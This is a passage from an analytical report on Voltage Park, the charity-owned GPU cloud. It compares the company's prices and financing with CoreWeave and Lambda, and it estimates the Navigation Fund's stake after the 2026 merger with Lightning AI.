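Voltage Park's discounts could have been worth far more than the fund's grants. *More Cloud GPUs on the Way* gives a 2023 starting price of $4.76 an hour for H100s at CoreWeave, a rival GPU cloud, which was $2.87 more than Voltage Park's. If customers rented 80 percent of Voltage Park's chip-hours for a year, that difference would come to about $480 million, nearly 14 times the fund's grants in 2024. The actual saving was surely smaller, because starting prices cover different services and big customers negotiate. Sacra's *Voltage Park Low-Cost H100 Strategy* attributes the low prices,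 which by then started at $1.99 an hour, to capital from the fund, which did not demand the profit margins that venture investors or lenders would.

Voltage Park's discounts at first helped mainly commercial AI developers, who were its main customers. Low prices serve a charitable purpose more clearly when they reach people who could not otherwise afford the computing, but Voltage Park did not publish how much of its capacity went to universities or nonprofits.

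Voltage Park's best-documented contribution went to academic research. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced that the company would provide one million hours of computing on H100 chips to the National AI Research Resource pilot, a program that gives American researchers and educators access to computing, data and AI models. Voltage Park also promised them expert support in using the time.

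At $1.99 per chip-hour, the contribution of one million chip-hours was worth $1.99 million, or about 6 percent of the fund's 2024 grants. It equals 114 chips running for a year, about 0.5 percent of the original fleet's capacity. The cost to Voltage Park would have been lower if the chips were otherwise idle. The contribution was still substantial for researchers. A university group running eight H100s around the clock for a month needs about 5,800 chip-hours, so one million would be enough for roughly 170 such month-long projects.

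## Comparison with investor-funded GPU clouds and the 2026 merger

CoreWeave and Lambda rent out the same kinds of Nvidia chips as Voltage Park did, but they paid for them with money from investors and lenders. Three former commodity traders founded CoreWeave, which has traded on the Nasdaq since March 2025. Lambda, founded in 2012, is still private. It first sold facial recognition software, then computers for AI researchers, and now earns most of its revenue from its GPU cloud.

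| | Voltage Park before the merger | CoreWeave | Lambda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of capital | The Navigation Fund, perhaps with later loans | Mostly debt, plus share sales | Private investors and debt |
| Who elects the board | The fund | Shareholders, with most votes in a special class of stock | Shareholders, probably under agreements with large investors |
| Who receives profits | The fund, for grants | Shareholders | Shareholders |
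| How owners cash out | Dividends or a sale of the company | Selling shares on the stock market | Private sales, then a listing expected in 2027 |
| What lenders can demand | Unknown, as is whether it borrowed | Interest, repayment and any collateral | Interest, repayment and the chips themselves |

### Lenders, founders and investors

CoreWeave is financed mostly by debt. It took on about $20.3 billion of new debt from 2023 to 2025 and raised about $3.1 billion from selling shares, according to cash-flow figures on edgar.tools, a site that republishes securities filings. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, puts the company's total debt at about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026. Interest for that quarter was $846 million, or 23% of revenue. Operating income, the profit before interest and tax, was $207 million, and the net loss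 was $709 million.

Lenders are paid before shareholders. If a company misses payments on a secured loan, the lender can usually seize the collateral, and many loan agreements also restrict dividends and further borrowing. For a GPU cloud, the collateral is often the chips and its customers' rental contracts. CoreWeave signs a customer to a contract lasting several years, borrows against the expected payments and buys the chips. Its *2025 Annual Report* describes this as tying its spending to "long-term contracted demand". CoreWeave expects its next loan of this kind to cost 7 to 7.5 percent a year, about half the yield on its junk bonds.

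Lambda borrows in a similar way. It took a $917 million loan against its GPUs, and *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes about $1 billion of debt for chips that Microsoft will lease. In October 2026 Lambda closed a $1.008 billion loan at a fixed 6.78 percent, which would cost about $68 million a year in interest once fully drawn. The money will pay for three deployments for two customers with strong credit ratings, according to *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

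These loans favor large customers on long contracts. A startup that wants 64 chips for three weeks gives a lender almost nothing to lend against. At its launch, Voltage Park complained that providers leased only large clusters for years at a time, and with no lender to satisfy, it was in a better position to offer smaller, shorter rentals. Companies with debt can still offer short rentals, though, as Lambda does by renting chips on demand.

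Control at CoreWeave was almost as concentrated as at Voltage Park. Its founders held 83 percent of the votes when it filed to go public, according to Fortune (2025). Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one. CoreWeave's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 106.7 million Class B and 419 million Class A shares at the end of January 2026, so 20 percent of the shares had about 72 percent of the votes. Holders of both classes could vote at the annual meeting in June, but the Class B holders would win any ordinary vote on which they agreed.

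The founders could also get rich from their shares, while the members of the Navigation Fund's board had no shares to sell. Fortune cites a report in The Information that each of the three founders sold at least $150 million of stock before the public offering. The total, at least $450 million, is not far below the price of Voltage Park's first 24,000 chips.

Lambda's owners are a more mixed group. By Sacra's count, Lambda has raised about $2.36 billion in equity since 2012. Its largest round, led by the holding company TWG Global in November 2025, raised more than $1.5 billion and valued Lambda at $5.9 billion. Lambda announced that Nvidia had joined an earlier $480 million round. Nvidia also supplies Lambda's chips and has agreed to rent about 10,000 of them back for $1.3 billion over four years, so it is Lambda's shareholder, supplier and customer. Nvidia could not have been a shareholder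 of Voltage Park while the Navigation Fund owned all of the company.

By August 2026 Lambda was negotiating to raise up to $3 billion more, at a valuation of $12 billion or higher, before a stock market listing expected the following year. *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO* (Dina, 2026) explains that new equity makes a listing easier to price, because nobody can confidently forecast the resale value of the chips backing the company's loans. In May Lambda had appointed Michel Combes, a former head of the phone company Sprint, as chief executive, and his predecessor, the co-founder Stephen Balaban, had become chief technology officer (Bloomberg, *AI Cloud Provider Lambda Taps Former Sprint CEO as New Leader*, 2026).

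### Did charity ownership allow lower prices?

The case for the Navigation Fund's ownership is that a charity can forgo the return that investors and lenders demand. In 2023, Voltage Park's starting price was $1.89 an hour, $2.87 less than CoreWeave's at the time.

The cost of capital can explain only part of that gap. The table shows how much each rented chip-hour must contribute to give the owner or lender a given yearly pre-tax return, if customers rent 80 percent of the hours on the original 24,000 chips.

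| Yearly return | If the chips and equipment cost $500 million | If they cost $900 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as on Treasury bills in 2024 | $0.15 | $0.27 |
| 7%, as on recent contract-backed loans | $0.21 | $0.37 |
| 15%, roughly the yield on CoreWeave's junk bonds | $0.45 | $0.80 |
| 25%, a common venture capital target | $0.74 | $1.34 |

Even a 25 percent return on the larger sum accounts for less than half of the $2.87 price gap. If the company had to earn that return after federal tax, it would account for $1.69, or 59 percent. The loan and bond rates come from 2026, and lenders in 2023 may have charged more because the collateral was unfamiliar. But some of the gap must have had other causes. Voltage Park at first rented out only bare-metal servers, and it was a newcomer with thousands of chips to rent out.

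Lambda's prices are further evidence that a GPU cloud can undercut CoreWeave without being owned by a charity. Sacra lists the PCIe version of the H100, which is slower than the version in most large clusters, at about $2.49 an hour from Lambda and $4.25 from CoreWeave. Lambda, which has venture investors, is thus 41 percent cheaper. Sacra does not date these prices, and rental rates have changed too much since 2023 for a fair comparison with Voltage Park's $1.89 or its later $1.99.

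The Navigation Fund also had good reasons to want a return. Invested in Treasury bills at 5 percent, $900 million would earn $45 million a year, more than the fund's total grants in 2024. Directors of a charity generally have a legal duty to manage its investments prudently. They may accept a lower return to serve a charitable purpose, but it is hard to argue that cheaper access to chips for a venture-backed chatbot company serves one. A fund that cared mainly about farm animals and the climate might well have wanted Voltage Park to charge as much as customers would pay.

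### Did it allow more patience?

Here the case for charity ownership is stronger, as long as Voltage Park had little or no debt. On the earlier estimate of $100 million a year in running costs, a debt-free Voltage Park renting out 80 percent of its GPU hours would cover its bills at about 59 cents an hour. If it had borrowed the $500 million at 7 percent and repaid it in equal installments over five years, it would owe about $122 million more a year and need $1.32 an hour to cover its bills. In a slump, the debt-free company could keep its machines running at prices that would put the borrower in default.

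Waiting can also be profitable. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August 2026 that even its older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier, according to Fortune (2026). An owner forced to sell H100s when prices were low would have missed the recovery. No one could have counted on that recovery, though, and chips wear out and become outdated while their owner waits.

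Investors can also be patient when they expect a company's value to grow. People who invested in Lambda in July 2021, when it was valued at $87.5 million, were still waiting for it to go public five years later. CoreWeave's shareholders and lenders have kept financing it through large losses. The Navigation Fund gave up sole ownership of Voltage Park 27 months after the company's launch. The fund kept shares in the merged company, so it did not exit its investment, but its decision to merge does not show unusual patience.

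### TensorDock and other commercial deals

Voltage Park behaved much like other technology companies. In March 2025 it bought TensorDock, a marketplace where independent owners rent out their GPUs, according to PrivSource's *Lightning AI Merges with Voltage Park to Create an AI-Native Cloud* (2026). The purchase let it earn money from chips it did not own and reach smaller customers.

Voltage Park also led an extension of the seed round of Matrice.ai, a startup whose software analyzes live camera video for energy, retail and public-sector customers in the Middle East and the Philippines. The two companies later partnered with the Qatari conglomerate JBK Group on a project to sell such systems in Qatar. These deals could make sense for a company that wanted more demand for its computing, but apart from the hope of profit, their connection to the fund's charitable causes is much harder to see.

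The fund would have needed a legal mechanism to oblige Voltage Park to keep prices low, favor researchers or promote AI safety. It could have written such a duty into the company's charter, made it a condition of the capital, or set up the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It is unclear whether the fund did any of these. Customers could not have enforced the launch statement's aim of making computing "accessible to all." As sole shareholder, the fund could have removed most such duties later, unless it had given an outsider the right to object.

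### The merger with Lightning AI

Voltage Park and Lightning AI announced on January 21, 2026, that they had completed their merger. Lightning AI was a software company best known for PyTorch Lightning, a free, open-source tool that simplifies the code needed to train AI models. The company's paid platform let customers build models and run them on rented chips. Voltage Park had the chips that Lightning AI lacked, but only basic software.

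The merged company is called Lightning AI and is based in New York. Lightning's founder, William Falcon, remained chief executive. Ozan Kaya, formerly Voltage Park's chief executive, became president, and Saurabh Giri remained chief product and technology officer. The company said that existing contracts would not change and that customers could keep using Lightning's software with other clouds. Falcon spoke of a cloud for everyone "from undergrads to Fortune 100 companies", but the announcement contains no commitment to charitable grants or discounts for researchers and does not mention the Navigation Fund.

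Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Voltage Park, reports a valuation of more than $2.5 billion. The companies reported over $500 million in annual recurring revenue, which is income from continuing customers projected over a year at the current rate. The valuation was about five times this revenue, compared with nearly eight times annualized revenue for Lambda in November 2025.

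The companies also said that their combined recurring revenue had grown from $18 million since 2024. That comparison is probably misleading. At $1.89 per GPU per hour, $18 million would pay for less than 5 percent of what Voltage Park's original chips could supply in a year. Either the $18 million dates from the first weeks of 2024, when Voltage Park was still installing those chips, or it covers Lightning's software business alone. Most of the $500 million very likely came from renting out GPUs. The merged fleet of about 36,000 would bring in that much if each GPU averaged $1.59 for every hour of the year.

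### How large was the fund's stake?

ChainCatcher, summarizing Forbes, says the fund would hold a "significant stake" but doesn't give its size.

| Stake | Value at $2.5 billion |
|---|---|
| 10% | $250 million |
| 20% | $500 million |
| 36% | $900 million |
| 50% | $1.25 billion |
| 60% | $1.5 billion |

The fund would need a 36 percent stake in the merged company to match the $900 million it reportedly put in, or 20 percent to match the $500 million price of the first chips. If it had instead held Treasury bills at 5 percent from October 2023 until the merger, $900 million would have grown to about $1 billion and $500 million to about $558 million. Matching those amounts would require stakes of about 40 and 22 percent. Any dividends or other cash from Voltage Park would lower these thresholds.

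The stake may have been larger than 36 percent. At 36 percent, the other shareholders, most of whom presumably came from Lightning, would own $1.6 billion of the company. Cooley, Lightning's law firm, mentions a $50 million investment in Lightning in November 2024, much less than the fund had spent on chips. Since Voltage Park brought the GPUs and probably most of the revenue, its owner could have bargained for more than half.

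But other details point to a smaller stake. "Significant" would be an odd word for a majority, and the merged company took its name and chief executive from Lightning. PrivSource lists Lightning as the buyer, although Voltage Park's owner could still hold most of the merged company if Lightning paid in shares. If Voltage Park had borrowed heavily to expand, its shares would have been worth less than its machines. There isn't enough evidence to estimate the size of the stake.

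### From sole owner to shareholder

Before the merger, the fund could replace Voltage Park's whole board on its own. Its power at Lightning AI depends on the size of its stake and on agreements with the other shareholders. In venture-backed companies, such agreements usually reserve board seats for particular groups, such as the founder and the largest investors, and may let some shareholders veto a sale or a new issue of shares. With 36 percent of the votes and no special rights, the fund could be outvoted on any decision that needs a simple majority. The merger announcement names the company's executives but none of its directors, so it is unclear whether the fund has a board seat.

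The fund's claim on profits also shrank. The launch promise covered any profit Voltage Park made, but a company must pay the same dividend on every share of the same class. If Lightning AI paid out $100 million in dividends and the fund held 36 percent of the shares, the fund would receive $36 million. Fast-growing technology companies seldom pay dividends, because their investors prefer that the money be spent on expansion.

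Other investors may have the right to be paid before the fund. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which let them take either their money back or their percentage of the price when the company is sold. Suppose one investor had paid $300 million for 12 percent of Lightning AI, the fund held 36 percent in ordinary shares, and a buyer then paid $1 billion for the company. The investor would take the $300 million, since 12 percent of the price would be only $120 million. The fund would get its share of what was left, about $286 million instead of $360 million. The kind of shares the fund received is not known.

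Selling shares is therefore the most likely way for the fund to turn its stake into grants. Charities generally pay no tax on the gains. If the fund owned 36 percent of the company and sold $60 million of shares a year, about what it says it now gives away, its stake would shrink by 2.4 percentage points a year at a constant valuation and last 15 years. A 20 percent stake would last a little over eight years. If the fund becomes a private foundation, the 20 percent limit on business holdings could force it to sell sooner.

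Shareholders in a private company often must offer their shares to the company or fellow investors before selling to anyone else, and a majority can sometimes force the rest to join a sale. After a stock market listing, early shareholders usually have to wait about six months before selling. The merger made a partial sale easier in one way, because the fund now owns part of a company with other investors and a published valuation.

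Lightning AI does not appear to have announced a new funding round since the merger, nor does the fund appear to have made a sale. If the fund controls more than half of Lightning AI, Schedule R of the fund's 2026 tax return should list the company and give the exact percentage. On the fund's usual timetable, that return would become public in early 2028.
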